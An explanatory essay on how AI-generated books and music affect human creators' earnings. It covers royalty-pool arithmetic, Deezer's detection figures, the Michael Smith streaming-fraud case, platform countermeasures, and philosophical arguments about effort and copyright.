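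The successful AI-heavy novels also share many rare phrases with existing books. The researchers defined a rare phrase as a run of at least five words that appears in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of web pages. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, compared with 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text and 19.1% in award-winning fiction. The overlap doesn't show that any book was copied from another, and popular human novelists reuse many phrases too. It has drawn attention mainly because courts are now considering whether AI companies' use of books for training harms the market for those books.

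### What readers gain

Readers gain some of what authors lose. If a reader buys a $3 AI-generated romance instead of a novelist's $5 book and enjoys it as much, the reader is $2 better off and the novelist loses her royalty on the sale.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the total benefit to readers as consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid. They compared the value of all ebooks released in a year with the value of only those with no detected AI. In the May version of their paper, AI books increased the surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers are assumed to swap one book for another.

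This estimate has changed a lot. In January 2026, before they used AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel thought that AI could eventually increase readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. The newest version of their paper says only that the gain is modest. Even 7% is small for a year in which AI more than doubled the number of new books, and the calculation doesn't subtract the time people spend searching through books they don't want.

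The estimate also assumes that human authors would have written the same books whether or not AI existed. That looks about right so far, since the number of books without detected AI has held steady. But if lower earnings eventually lead novelists to write less, readers will also lose the books those novelists would have written, and the estimate doesn't count that loss.

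## What happens to human creators' pay on platforms that share a royalty pool?

Most music streaming services pay musicians from a royalty pool, a sum that the platform divides among rights holders according to use. A musician can therefore lose income even if she keeps all her listeners, because plays of generated tracks reduce her share of the pool. A novelist, by contrast, loses money to a generated romance only if it wins a reader who would otherwise have bought her book. The measured loss to musicians is small so far. On Deezer, a French streaming service, generated tracks make up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of listening. Most of that listening comes from fraudsters' software, and Deezer doesn't pay royalties on those plays.

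### How a platform divides the pool

Most services divide the money pro rata, which means that every stream in a given month earns the same amount. Suppose the pool is $1,000,000 and subscribers play 250 million songs:

rate per stream = pool ÷ total streams = 1,000,000 ÷ 250,000,000 = $0.004.

A singer with a million streams earns $4,000. Now suppose that generated tracks add 25 million streams and the pool stays the same:

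1,000,000 ÷ 275,000,000 ≈ $0.00364.

The singer still has a million streams, but she earns $3,636, or 9.1% less. Every other musician on the service loses the same proportion.

This example assumes that people play generated tracks on top of their usual listening, perhaps by leaving them on overnight. If people play generated tracks instead of other music, the total stays at 250 million and the rate stays at $0.004, but the human musicians share only $900,000. As a group they lose 10%, but only those whose listeners switched lose income. The singer might lose nothing or half her income. The pool could also grow if generated music attracted new subscribers, though in the first example it would have to reach $1.1 million to bring the rate back to $0.004.

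Tracks that nobody plays don't reduce anyone else's royalties. If a mass producer uploads a million songs and they get no streams, the singer still earns $4,000. Upload counts therefore don't measure lost income, although a larger catalogue raises the platform's storage costs and may make new musicians harder to find.

Some platforms instead use user-centric payment, in which each subscriber's money goes only to the musicians that subscriber plays. Suppose Ana and Ben each contribute $7 a month. Ana plays a singer 100 times, and Ben plays generated background music 900 times while he sleeps. User-centric payment gives the singer Ana's $7, while a shared pool divided by number of plays gives the singer $1.40.

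| | Singer | Mass producer |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $1.40 | $12.60 |
| User-centric | $7.00 | $7.00 |

With or without AI, user-centric payment helps musicians whose fans listen to a modest amount of music and hurts those whose fans listen a lot. If Ben played only the singer's songs and Ana played only generated tracks, the singer would earn more under pro rata. SoundCloud has paid many independent musicians by the user-centric method since 2021, but the largest services still mostly use pro rata.

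### Uploads and listening

Deezer started detecting AI music in January 2025, when it received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day. The later figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), a company announcement.

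| | November 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tracks uploaded per day | over 50,000 | 60,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all uploads | 34% | 39% | over 50% on peak days |
| Share of all streams | about 0.5% | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams that were fraudulent | up to 70% | up to 85% in 2025 | up to 85% in 2025 |

Generated tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, but they reduce human musicians' pay by less than that because Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. Of every 1,000 streams, 10 to 30 are of generated tracks. If 85% of those are fraudulent, 1.5 to 4.5 earn royalties. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams are fraudulent, which leaves 920 that earn royalties. Generated tracks therefore receive about 0.2% to 0.5% of the pool, and a musician who would otherwise earn $1,000 from Deezer loses about $2 to $5. She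 would lose more if a lot of fraud went undetected.

The same figures show that most streaming fraud on Deezer doesn't involve tracks identified as AI-generated. Of the 80 fraudulent streams in every 1,000, at most about 26 are of music identified as fully AI-generated. The other 54 or more are of ordinary recordings or tracks that Deezer's software didn't recognise as generated.

These are Deezer's own estimates, and the company sells its detection software to other firms. It also keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations, so their share of listening could be higher on services that don't. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none.

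The 57% figure sounds like heavy exposure, but it takes very few generated tracks to produce it. Suppose each newcomer brought 500 songs and every song had the same chance of being generated. A chance of about one in 600 would be enough:

1 − (599/600)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 57%.

Forecasts are much worse than these measurements. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Dilution of a streaming pool could cause a loss that large by itself only if generated tracks took about a quarter of all paid streams, which is at least fifty times their present share on Deezer by the calculation above.

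### The Michael Smith case

A mass producer can use fraud to earn money from songs that nobody wants to hear. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out that a platform has a finite sum for royalties, so every payment to a fraudster leaves less for everyone else. The best-documented example is Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024.

The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes his method in detail. Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open thousands of streaming accounts in invented names. He paid with debit cards issued to fictitious employees of his company. On rented cloud computers, software then made the accounts play his own songs around the clock, while other services disguised the fact that all the traffic came from his house. In October 2017 he emailed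 himself this calculation:

52 cloud accounts × 20 streaming accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day.

Smith expected half a cent per stream, which came to $3,307 a day or $1.2 million a year. Each fake account would bring in about $95 a month. He mostly bought family plans, which were the cheapest way to open many accounts. If a plan for six people cost $15 a month, each account would have cost him $2.50 a month.

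That profit depended on pro-rata division. Under user-centric payment, an account could never earn its owner more than the royalty share of its own subscription. If the platform paid out 70% of its revenue, a $2.50 account would return $1.75, and Smith would have lost money on every one. Opening thousands of new accounts would be pointless, though a fraudster could still hijack real people's accounts.

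Smith's main problem was that he didn't have enough songs. Platforms notice when an unknown song suddenly gets a million plays, so he had to spread the streams across many songs. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote to two partners in December 2018. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material.

Under a February 2019 contract, an AI music company would supply Smith with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, and he would pay the larger of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. By June he reported income of about $110,000 a month. Fifteen per cent of that is $16,500, or $1.65 a song if the company delivered the full 10,000. The files were named with random letters and numbers, so Smith generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Knuckles".

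Smith's accounts played his songs 80.9 million times in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread over 100 songs, that would be 809,000 plays each, enough to make each look like a hit. Prosecutors said he had hundreds of thousands of songs. With 200,000, each would need only about 400 plays that month. Having so many AI-generated songs made the fake listeners much harder to spot, although AI did not supply the listeners themselves.

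A distributor first questioned one of his songs in March 2018, and a streaming platform accused him of fraud a year later. He denied everything and continued for another five years. In February 2024 he boasted of four billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The indictment had alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties. Smith agreed to give up $8,091,843.64, The Music Network reports. He was the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States, though Denmark had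 already prosecuted one.

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme didn't really affect any artists or songwriters, which is nearly true for any one musician. The scheme brought in $8 million over seven years, or about $1.15 million a year, while Spotify alone paid the music industry about $10 billion in 2024. Even if all the money had come from Spotify's pool, a musician earning $20,000 a year there would have lost a little over $2 a year. But the $8 million still belonged to other people, and a hundred similar schemes would cost the same musician about $230 a year.

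Smith's crime was lying about who was listening. If real subscribers had chosen to play "Zygotic Washstands" four billion times, he could have kept the money, and human musicians would have lost just as much.

### The Copyright Office's inquiry

The day after the sentencing, the U.S. Copyright Office opened the inquiry into streaming fraud that Representative Fitzgerald had requested in May. In *Music Streaming Fraud*, the office asks how common the fraud is, what drives it, how well current defences work, and whether companies or Congress should do more. The inquiry covers bot networks like Smith's, click farms (rooms of people or phones that play songs for money), playlist stuffing and the hijacking of real accounts.

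The U.S. Copyright Office originally asked for comments by 23 November 2026 and replies by 21 December. On 5 November it extended the comment deadline, according to a list of notices in its *eCO Updates Effective January 5* (2026).

Several industry groups had already presented their arguments to Smith's judge. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance blamed fraud on a "perceived lack of a legal risk" and wanted prison sentences as a deterrent. Prosecution can deter somebody like Smith, who lived in North Carolina and used American banks, but it will do less to stop fraudsters in countries that won't cooperate. Technical defences matter more in those cases. Distributors can check customers' identities before accepting their songs, and platforms can refuse to pay for suspicious streams.

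Those defences have an advantage over rules about AI because they apply to fake plays however someone made the song. An identity check shouldn't hurt an honest musician who uses AI. She could still lose out if a promoter she hired bought fake plays without telling her, or if a fraudster added her song to a playlist for bots to disguise the fraud, but musicians who don't use AI face the same risk.

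The law firm Venable (2026) sees the danger in how abundance changes incentives, not in abundance itself. Smith's emails support this view. He had run bots for about a year before he used AI, but he couldn't expand until songs became cheap.

### Leaving generated tracks out of recommendations

When Deezer detects an AI-generated track, it removes the track from its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Mass producers then have to find listeners through search, social media or their own advertising, which is expensive when each song earns a few dollars.

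Nobody knows how much Deezer's policy of excluding AI-generated tracks from its recommendations has affected their share of streams. That share rose from about 0.5% in November 2025 to 1–3% two months later, but it might have risen further without the policy. To measure the effect, Deezer would have to keep recommending some generated tracks, chosen at random, and compare their streams with those of the excluded tracks. The policy also can't reduce fraud, because bots play whatever their owners program them to play.

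The policy covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so a band that uses AI to clean up a recording should be safe. A songwriter who writes her own words and melody but has an AI system perform them is less secure. Deezer's software detects the sound of generators such as Suno and Udio, and it may not distinguish her recording from one made with a single line of instructions. Her recording would then be excluded from recommendations even though she owns the copyright in the song.

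### Withholding royalties

Tidal has gone further than Deezer by refusing to pay for music that is 100% AI-generated, though it still lets people upload it. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reports that Tidal also bars such music from direct sales to fans. If Tidal could identify every generated track, the policy would protect human musicians almost completely from dilution of its royalty pool and leave mass producers little reason to upload there.

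A rule that covers only "100%" AI-generated music can be evaded, because a producer could hum over each track for five minutes and say that a person performed part of it. For 10,000 songs that would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, which is tedious but quicker than writing 10,000 songs. He could also have software vary one recording of his voice. A stricter rule would apply to him, but also to musicians who use AI for a drum part. Bandcamp chose a stricter rule in 2026, banning music that comes wholly or in substantial part from AI, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). Fans there buy music directly from the artist, so Bandcamp has no streaming pool to protect, but it does want to attract people who care who made the music.

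Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. A mass producer with 10,000 songs at 500 streams each has five million streams, worth $20,000 at $0.004 per stream, but under this rule he gets nothing for the recordings. A teenager with three songs at 500 streams each loses $6. The rule is crude, but it works against large catalogues of barely played songs without anyone having to detect AI.

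The threshold would have done less to stop Smith. If all of his 80.9 million monthly streams had been on Spotify, they could have pushed about 970,000 songs past it in a year.

### Removing tracks

Spotify deleted more than 75 million tracks over 12 months. We Rave You describes them as AI-generated, but Venable calls them spam, which also includes duplicate uploads and very short tracks that exist only to collect royalties. People were making both before generative AI became popular. The figure therefore doesn't show how many AI-generated tracks Spotify had, or how much money the removals saved for other musicians, since that depends on how often people or bots had played the deleted tracks.

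In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would remove AI-generated tracks that had been used for fraud or had not been streamed for at least six months (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). CMU's *AI-generated tracks now account for more than 50% of Deezer's uploads* notes that platforms had mostly deleted AI-generated tracks only when they had evidence of manipulation. Deleting tracks that nobody plays won't raise anyone's pay, but it will save storage and reduce clutter in search results.

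A mass producer can keep his tracks online by playing each one twice a year. At Smith's rate, a single bot could do this for 10,000 songs in about a month. A hobbyist who used AI to make a song for her grandmother's funeral may not think to do the same. If she doesn't, Deezer would delete her song but keep an equally unpopular one by a human guitarist.

### Labels and filters

Labelling AI-generated music lets listeners decide whether to play it, without changing the mass producer's royalty rate. Deezer began labelling it in June 2025 and has tagged more than 14 million albums. Spotify and Tidal have also promised to identify it, but 404 Media found plenty of unlabelled generated tracks on Spotify. On Tidal, it found that the country act Breaking Rust described itself as AI-generated, while the page for The Velvet Sundown, another AI act, had no description.

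Most listeners need such labels to recognize generated music. In a test for Deezer's 2025 survey, people heard two generated songs and one human one, and 97% couldn't tell them apart. In the 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on both generated and AI-assisted music.

A single label for generated songs and for human performances that use AI for tasks such as mastering would be unfair to people who use AI as a tool, because listeners may avoid both. Wendel reports that 54% of respondents would find it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept that artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track. Separate labels would be fairer, but software can't easily measure how much a person contributed, so the platform would have to trust what musicians declare. Any loss of listeners would then fall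 mostly on the musicians who declare their AI use honestly.

Deezer also plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets users remove generated music from their search results. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out. The switch will probably affect human musicians' pay less than one would expect from that figure, because the people most likely to turn it on already avoid generated music. It also can't affect streams by bots, because their owners will leave it off.

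### Limiting uploads

Amazon caps the number of new titles that a self-publisher can release. In September 2023 it set the limit at three a day for each account, and it lets publishers ask for an exception. A person can therefore still release

3 × 365 = 1,095 books a year.

Coral Hart's roughly 200 novels in 2025 were less than a fifth of what the cap allows. The cap helps fight spam by stopping people from uploading thousands of titles in a weekend, but it doesn't slow down anyone who wants readers.

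A cap of one book a month would have cut Hart's output by about 95%. It would still have allowed the 10 to 12 books a year that she wrote without AI, so it would affect almost no human novelists. But it would hurt a small press that publishes 30 authors, and a retired writer who wants to put her entire backlist online. Amazon could make exceptions for both if it could tell a small press from a mass producer with many pen names. Even so, a low cap is one of the few measures that slow mass production without penalising the use of AI, because it would not affect a careful author who works with AI on one novel a year.

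In music, a low cap would do little against fraud by established producers. Smith needed hundreds of thousands of songs, but he could have split them among many distributors and false names, as he did with his listeners.

### What collecting societies accept

Streaming services usually pay into separate pools for recordings and for the songs themselves. The recording money goes to performers and record companies, normally through a distributor. In the United States, the songwriters' money goes through collecting societies such as ASCAP and BMI, and through the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that handles royalties for reproducing songs. These bodies divide the money according to streaming data from the services.

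In October 2025 ASCAP, BMI and their Canadian counterpart SOCAN announced that they would accept songs partly generated by AI but not songs generated entirely by AI. This rule works well for honest users of AI, since a lyricist who writes the words and has AI compose the tune can register the song. It excludes songs made by typing a single prompt.

It is weaker as a defence against mass production. It doesn't cover the larger pool, for recordings, so a producer whom ASCAP turns away can still collect the performer's share through his distributor. The societies also rely on members to tell them how a song was written. Smith's partners had agreed that he would own all the rights in the generated songs, and he obtained songwriting royalties by lying to the Mechanical Licensing Collective about his streams. Someone willing to do that would probably also be willing to claim that he had written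 the lyrics.

A collecting society has an advantage over a streaming service because it deals with named songwriters and can see how many songs each one registers. If a member registers 5,000 songs in a month, the society could hold back their royalties until they show drafts or project files for a random sample. Checking 20 songs would take little work, and an honest songwriter with a dozen songs would rarely face such a check.

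### Marks for human authors

The Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for US writers, offers a Human Authored certification mark that lets novelists identify their own books as human-written, rather than trying to find and label generated ones. An author signs a statement that a person wrote the text, with minor uses of AI such as spell-checking allowed, and can then put the mark on the cover.

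The mark does not stop anyone from publishing generated novels or sharing in the fund that pays for Kindle Unlimited loans. It can help the novelist only if readers notice it and prefer books that carry it. The Guild relies mainly on authors' honesty, but it can take action against someone who misuses the mark because it is a trademark. If the mark turns out to sell books, a mass producer with 21 pen names might risk misusing it, so its use will need more checking as it becomes more effective.

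A writer who spends months rewriting a generated draft can't honestly use the mark. That is reasonable, since the mark shows how someone wrote a book, not whether it is any good. But if the mark became common, readers might suspect every book without it, and novelists who had never used AI would have to apply just to avoid suspicion.

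## Is it unfair that little effort can compete with much?

When Tidal withholds royalties from generated tracks or Bandcamp bans them, the tracks' makers lose money, though they have usually broken no law. Supporters of such rules say that human creators face unfair competition. For example, a novelist may spend a year on one romance, which is then listed beside forty that a mass producer made in an afternoon each. "Unfair" could mean four things here, and each depends on different facts.

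| Complaint | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Costs: he makes a book for $20, while hers costs $20,000 | The books compete for the same readers |
| Rights: the law protects his book as fully as hers | Copyright covers text that he barely shaped |
| Disclosure: buyers can't tell which books AI wrote | He keeps quiet about it, and some buyers would mind |
| Training: his tool exists because of books like hers | The developer copied those books without permission or payment |

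The gap in costs is very large. The complaint about rights is mostly wrong in the United States, where unedited AI text gets no copyright, but it may be right in Britain while section 9(3) remains law. Undisclosed AI text is common on Amazon, though nobody knows how many buyers would have chosen differently had they known. The facts about training vary by developer.

### Does work create a right?

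John Locke, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people come to own things by working on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* explains, he reasoned that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. When a woman clears a field that nobody owns, her labour becomes an inseparable part of the field. Anyone who took the field would also take her labour, so she has a right to control the field. On this view, a novelist owns her book because she made it out of words and plots that were free for everyone to use.

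Philosophers have attacked the idea that mixing your labour with a thing makes it yours. Robert Nozick asked why you should gain the thing rather than lose the labour. If you pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, you don't own the sea. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon objected that if labour creates ownership, the second person to work on a thing should have as good a claim as the first. Nozick's objection does little to weaken the novelist's claim, since there was no manuscript before she wrote it. Proudhon's is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to own AI output, because thousands of writers worked on the books that trained the model.

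The philosopher Adam Moore defends a simpler version of Locke's argument. In his example, Smith invents an excellent recipe for spicy noodles after weeks of failed attempts, and agrees to share it with Jones if Jones keeps it secret. Moore thinks the bargain is fair because Smith has some claim to his recipe and Jones could invent his own. But if Jones does invent his own, he can open a noodle shop next door, because Smith's work gives him a claim to the recipe but not to the customers. Similarly, the novelist's labour gives her a good claim against someone who pirates her book, but none against someone who sells a different romance.

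Locke has also influenced American judges. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, points out that the Supreme Court cited Locke in 1984 when it held that the intangible products of a person's "labour and invention" can be property. That case concerned trade secrets. Seven years later, in *Feist*, the Court rejected labour as a basis for copyright protection.

Scholars still use Locke to defend copyright. Merges (2011), in *Justifying Intellectual Property*, draws on Locke, Immanuel Kant and John Rawls to argue that intellectual property rights fairly reward effort. The philosopher Edwin Hettinger had objected that an author's labour accounts for only part of a book's market value, so it can't justify a right to all of it. Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, replies that by "labour" Locke meant production, mental as well as physical, rather than an amount of toil.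 If Mossoff is right, Locke's theory doesn't favour slow writers over fast ones, and it covers even a poem written in a minute, provided that the poet wrote it.

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, likens prompting to commissioning an artist, as the Copyright Office does, and concludes that labour can justify a right only in what the user made, such as the prompts or later edits. This is a problem for mass producers, because owning an 80,000-word novel in return for one paragraph of instructions would be far out of proportion to the work.

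In *Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability*, Tianxiang He (2026) calls copyright in AI-generated content a windfall and appeals to the old principle that people should not reap where they have not sown. The law professor James Grimmelmann has suggested that the windfall might not matter, because if one user owns a generated picture, nobody else loses anything they were due, and anyone who likes the idea can generate another. This argument is fairly persuasive for one picture but much less so for 10,000 short melodies, because each melody would give the owner another excuse to demand money from a songwriter.

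### Effort per book and effort per person

A person can deserve something without having a right to it. A runner who trains for years may deserve to win a race and still lose it fairly. The novelist might say that even if her labour gives her no legal claim, she deserves to earn more than somebody who hardly tried.

But a mass producer may work just as many hours as she does. At $20 an hour, her first-copy cost of $20,000 represents 1,000 hours. If he spends five hours on each of 200 novels, he also works 1,000 hours. What differs is the effort per book. Suppose each of his books earned half as much as hers, which is roughly the gap that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured between AI-heavy books and those with no AI text. His income for the same hours would be

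200 × ½ = 100 times hers.

Real mass producers probably do much worse than this, since the average book from Coral Hart's catalogue sold about 250 copies. Still, the example shows that he could earn far more for an hour's work, which is what bothers people.

It is unfair for little effort to compete with much only if pay should depend on hours worked, and in publishing it never has. Georges Simenon often finished a novel in under two weeks, and few people think he should have earned less per copy than writers who took three years. Some novelists work for a decade on a book that sells 200 copies. Copyright gives each of these writers control over the copying of their work, and readers decide how well it sells.

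A better argument about what people deserve is based on what each person contributed. Simenon wrote his sentences, however quickly. A mass producer who uploads raw output has contributed an idea, some money and the work of selling, much as a publisher does. He may deserve a publisher's profit, but not an author's credit or copyright. This supports the complaint about rights and, if he credits himself on the cover as the writer, the one about disclosure. It doesn't support an objection by the novelist to his low costs.

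### Losing a living

The novelist may care more about whether she can keep writing than about what she deserves. In *The Concept of Property in the Digital Era*, Merges (2008) asks why society should protect writers and musicians from new technology when it let telegraphers, telephone operators and travel agents lose their jobs. He answers that "creative professionals", people who make a living from high-quality work, produce something the public would miss. He accepts that many artists would create without pay, but argues that they would have less time to practise, revise and develop.

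Merges's best example is Giuseppe Verdi, who composed 14 operas in the 1840s and complained of working like a galley slave. Italian copyright law then grew stronger, and Verdi and his publisher learned to charge theatres for each performance. He wrote seven operas in the 1850s, two in the 1860s and one in each of the next three decades. Copyright income let him spend more time on each work. Merges takes the example from the economist F. M. Scherer, who could not show that copyright increased the number of composers, so the evidence is more about how composers worked than how many there were.

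Mass generation could reduce what each book earns, so that novelists have to finish more books or take another job. Launch revenue for self-published novels without AI text fell in most genres between 2023 and 2025, although how much AI contributed is uncertain. Tianxiang He adds that for people who find new work, writing prompts may not offer the satisfaction or dignity of their old craft.

However, Merges was defending writers against copying. A mass producer who copies nobody can ruin a novelist without violating her property rights, so stronger copyright wouldn't protect her. Merges also wrote that digital technologies "have not, in my opinion, fundamentally made creativity any easier", which was reasonable in 2008 but is hard to defend now.

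The argument also doesn't show that anyone has wronged the novelist. Telegraphers who lost their work had rent to pay too. If writers should get help that telegraphers didn't, the reason is that readers would lose books they value. That could justify public grants or a platform rule that favours slow work, but it is a weak reason to protect a novelist whose readers are just as happy with a generated romance.

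### What happened when cameras replaced painters

In the 1840s and 1850s, photographers took over much of the trade in small portraits. A miniature painter needed years of training and several sittings, while a photographer could produce a likeness in minutes and charge much less. Some painters became photographers or coloured photographs by hand, and others lost their trade. Few people today think the photographers treated these painters unfairly by charging less.

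In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde, citing how he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, setting and light. It considered what he had contributed, not how long he had taken. In 1979 a US government commission applied the same thinking to computers, which it compared to cameras and typewriters. Elmahjub thinks the comparison no longer works because an AI system determines so much of the expression. That is a good reason to deny copyright to someone who only typed a prompt, but it doesn't make losing work to AI any less fair than losing work to photography was for painters. They would have lost their customers however much control the photographer had.

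The comparison with photography is much weaker on disclosure and training. Buyers could see that a photograph wasn't a painting, but most listeners in Deezer's test couldn't tell a generated song from a human one. AI developers also copied millions of existing works to train their models, which the inventors of the camera didn't do. An illustrator can accept what happened to portrait painters and still object that a developer used her drawings without permission to make the tool that replaced her.

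Public acceptance of photography doesn't prove that the painters were treated fairly, either. Customers enjoyed cheap portraits, while a small group of skilled people bore much of the harm. A society could welcome photography and still help the painters retrain.

### Readers and new creators

Cheaper books benefit readers, but the gain to society can be smaller than the price cut suggests. Suppose 1,000 people who would have bought the novel at $5 instead buy a generated romance at $3 and enjoy it equally, and each copy of either book costs $1 to supply. The readers save $2,000, the mass producer earns $2,000 after costs, and the novelist loses $4,000, so the total gain is zero. Society would save the $20,000 cost of producing her first copy only if she stopped writing.

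The gain comes from readers who would otherwise have gone without. If another 500 readers would each pay up to $4, a price of $3 leaves them $500 better off together, the producer makes $1,000 from them, and nobody loses anything. Readers also gain if AI supplies books that no human author was writing, such as a mystery set in a small town or a romance in a language with few novelists. These benefits are a good reason not to ban generated works, but they do not excuse misleading readers about what they are buying.

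AI also lets beginners produce work that once took years of practice. Someone with a family story to tell and no skill at prose could rarely afford to hire a trained writer, but can now generate a manuscript for a few dollars.

For some people with disabilities, the change is even greater. The country singer Randy Travis had a stroke in 2013 that severely limited his speech. In 2024 he released a new song. His team used AI to turn another singer's performance into Travis's voice. The US Copyright Office registered the recording because AI had served as a tool and had not generated the expression. Someone who can't hold a pencil might describe a drawing to an AI and correct the result region by region, and someone who can't type for long might dictate scenes and have AI tidy the transcript.

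A rule that rewarded effort would have odd results for disabled people who use AI to write or make art. AI is meant to remove effort, yet a disabled artist who uses it may still work harder on a picture than anyone else. A ban on all AI use would be worse, since it would exclude these people. Even a label could drive readers away from a disabled author if it didn't distinguish dictating a book from generating one.

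But access to a tool doesn't justify letting one person flood a market. Travis needed AI to make a single song. A cap of one book a month would leave nearly every disabled novelist free to publish, and those who write without AI face the same flood of books as everyone else. New creators can also benefit without copyright in raw output. The person with the family story can still generate it, print it and give it to her relatives.

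Merges thought society did not have to choose between professionals and amateurs, because both could thrive under strong property rights, though there would be slightly less amateur work. In 2008 amateurs mostly posted videos and remixes, which did not replace a professional's novel. Now a beginner can generate a romance with AI and sell it beside the novelist's at a lower price, so the two groups' interests conflict more than he expected.

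### What people thought of AI art when money was at stake

In 2024, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles tested how the public judges the effort behind generated pictures by holding an online competition for pictures made with DALL-E 3, an image generator (*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, 2025). Of the 432 US residents whose answers they analysed, 95 made a picture and judged only their own, 169 made one and also judged four from the first group, and 168 only judged. The makers of the ten best-rated pictures won $25 each and a place in an online gallery.

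Participants spent about six minutes on a picture and typically generated two before choosing one. They then rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed slightly that the maker had used creativity (0.64) and put in effort (0.46), and were neutral on skill (−0.09). Participants who only judged gave lower ratings than competitors gave themselves. The reported averages and differences imply that, for effort, the judges averaged about 0.2 and the competitors about 1.0.

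Participants also said who counted as an author and who should be allowed to display and copy the picture. They could choose several answers.

| Possible author or owner | Average agreement that they are an author | Share who would give them commercial rights |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wrote the prompt | 0.51 | over 60% |
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | about 50% |
| The AI model | 0.03 | about 19% |
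| Company that developed the model | −0.48 | about 33% |

Only about 9% would let everyone use the pictures commercially. Most participants therefore disagreed with the US Copyright Office, which gives the user no copyright in the picture itself. But they credited the artists whose work was in the training data at least as much as the user, which suggests some sympathy for the complaint about training. The researchers had told everyone that such models learn from human-made pictures, which may have increased the artists' share.

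Self-interest showed most clearly in the ratings that decided the prizes. On a scale from 0 to 10, makers who judged only their own pictures scored them 1.7 points higher than competitors did and 2.0 points higher than neutral judges, who had nothing to win. Competitors could have marked their rivals down, but they scored rivals' pictures about the same as the neutral judges did and gave the makers more credit for creativity and skill.

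Competitors showed no such bias on questions about authorship and rights, which carried no prize. They even rated other people 0.65 points higher than themselves as authors. Lima and colleagues suggest that the competitors may have feared being held responsible if a picture infringed copyright, or may have come to value the human part more after seeing how different the other pictures were.

The experiment dealt with single pictures. Nobody judged a catalogue of thousands or compared a generated picture with one that took a painter a month, so the experiment can't show whether the public thinks bulk competition is fair. It does give a reason for caution about testimony from novelists and mass producers, who both have far more than $25 at stake when they describe how much their own work is worth.

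### An honest producer with a licensed tool

Suppose the mass producer prints "written by AI" on every cover and uses a model trained only on books whose authors agreed and were paid. His buyers know what they are getting, so the complaint about disclosure no longer applies. It applies again if a shop hides the label, or if a rival doesn't disclose his use of AI and takes sales from both the mass producer and the novelist. Outright lies are easier to deal with than failure to disclose. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned sellers about deceptive claims over AI content, and a lawyer whom Tianxiang He cites says that selling generated work as a person's is false advertising.

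Licensing also removes most of the complaint about training. Even when a model is unlicensed, that complaint is mainly against the developer, although the producer benefits from what the developer did. A novelist who refused a licence may still lose readers to a tool that other authors helped to build, but those authors were free to sell their work for that purpose, just as they would be free to teach a writing class full of her future rivals. They may still have been paid unfairly, especially if they agreed before they knew how much business the tool would take from them.

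A licence wouldn't protect her job, however, because a model trained with everyone's consent could produce just as many romances at nearly the same cost. Slater (2025) observes in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* that job protection has become a central argument in the dispute over training.

Honesty and licensing don't affect the complaint about rights. In Britain, section 9(3) could still give the producer far more rights than his contribution justifies. In the United States, the complaint is weak unless he misleads the Copyright Office.

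The novelist's costs are also still higher than her rival's, and she may still have to give up writing. But he has deceived nobody, taken nothing from her and sold readers a book they chose, so she can't fairly say that he cheated by making it in an afternoon. She can reasonably ask readers, platforms or the government to support novels that take a year to write.

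## Would granting or denying copyright in generated works help human creators?

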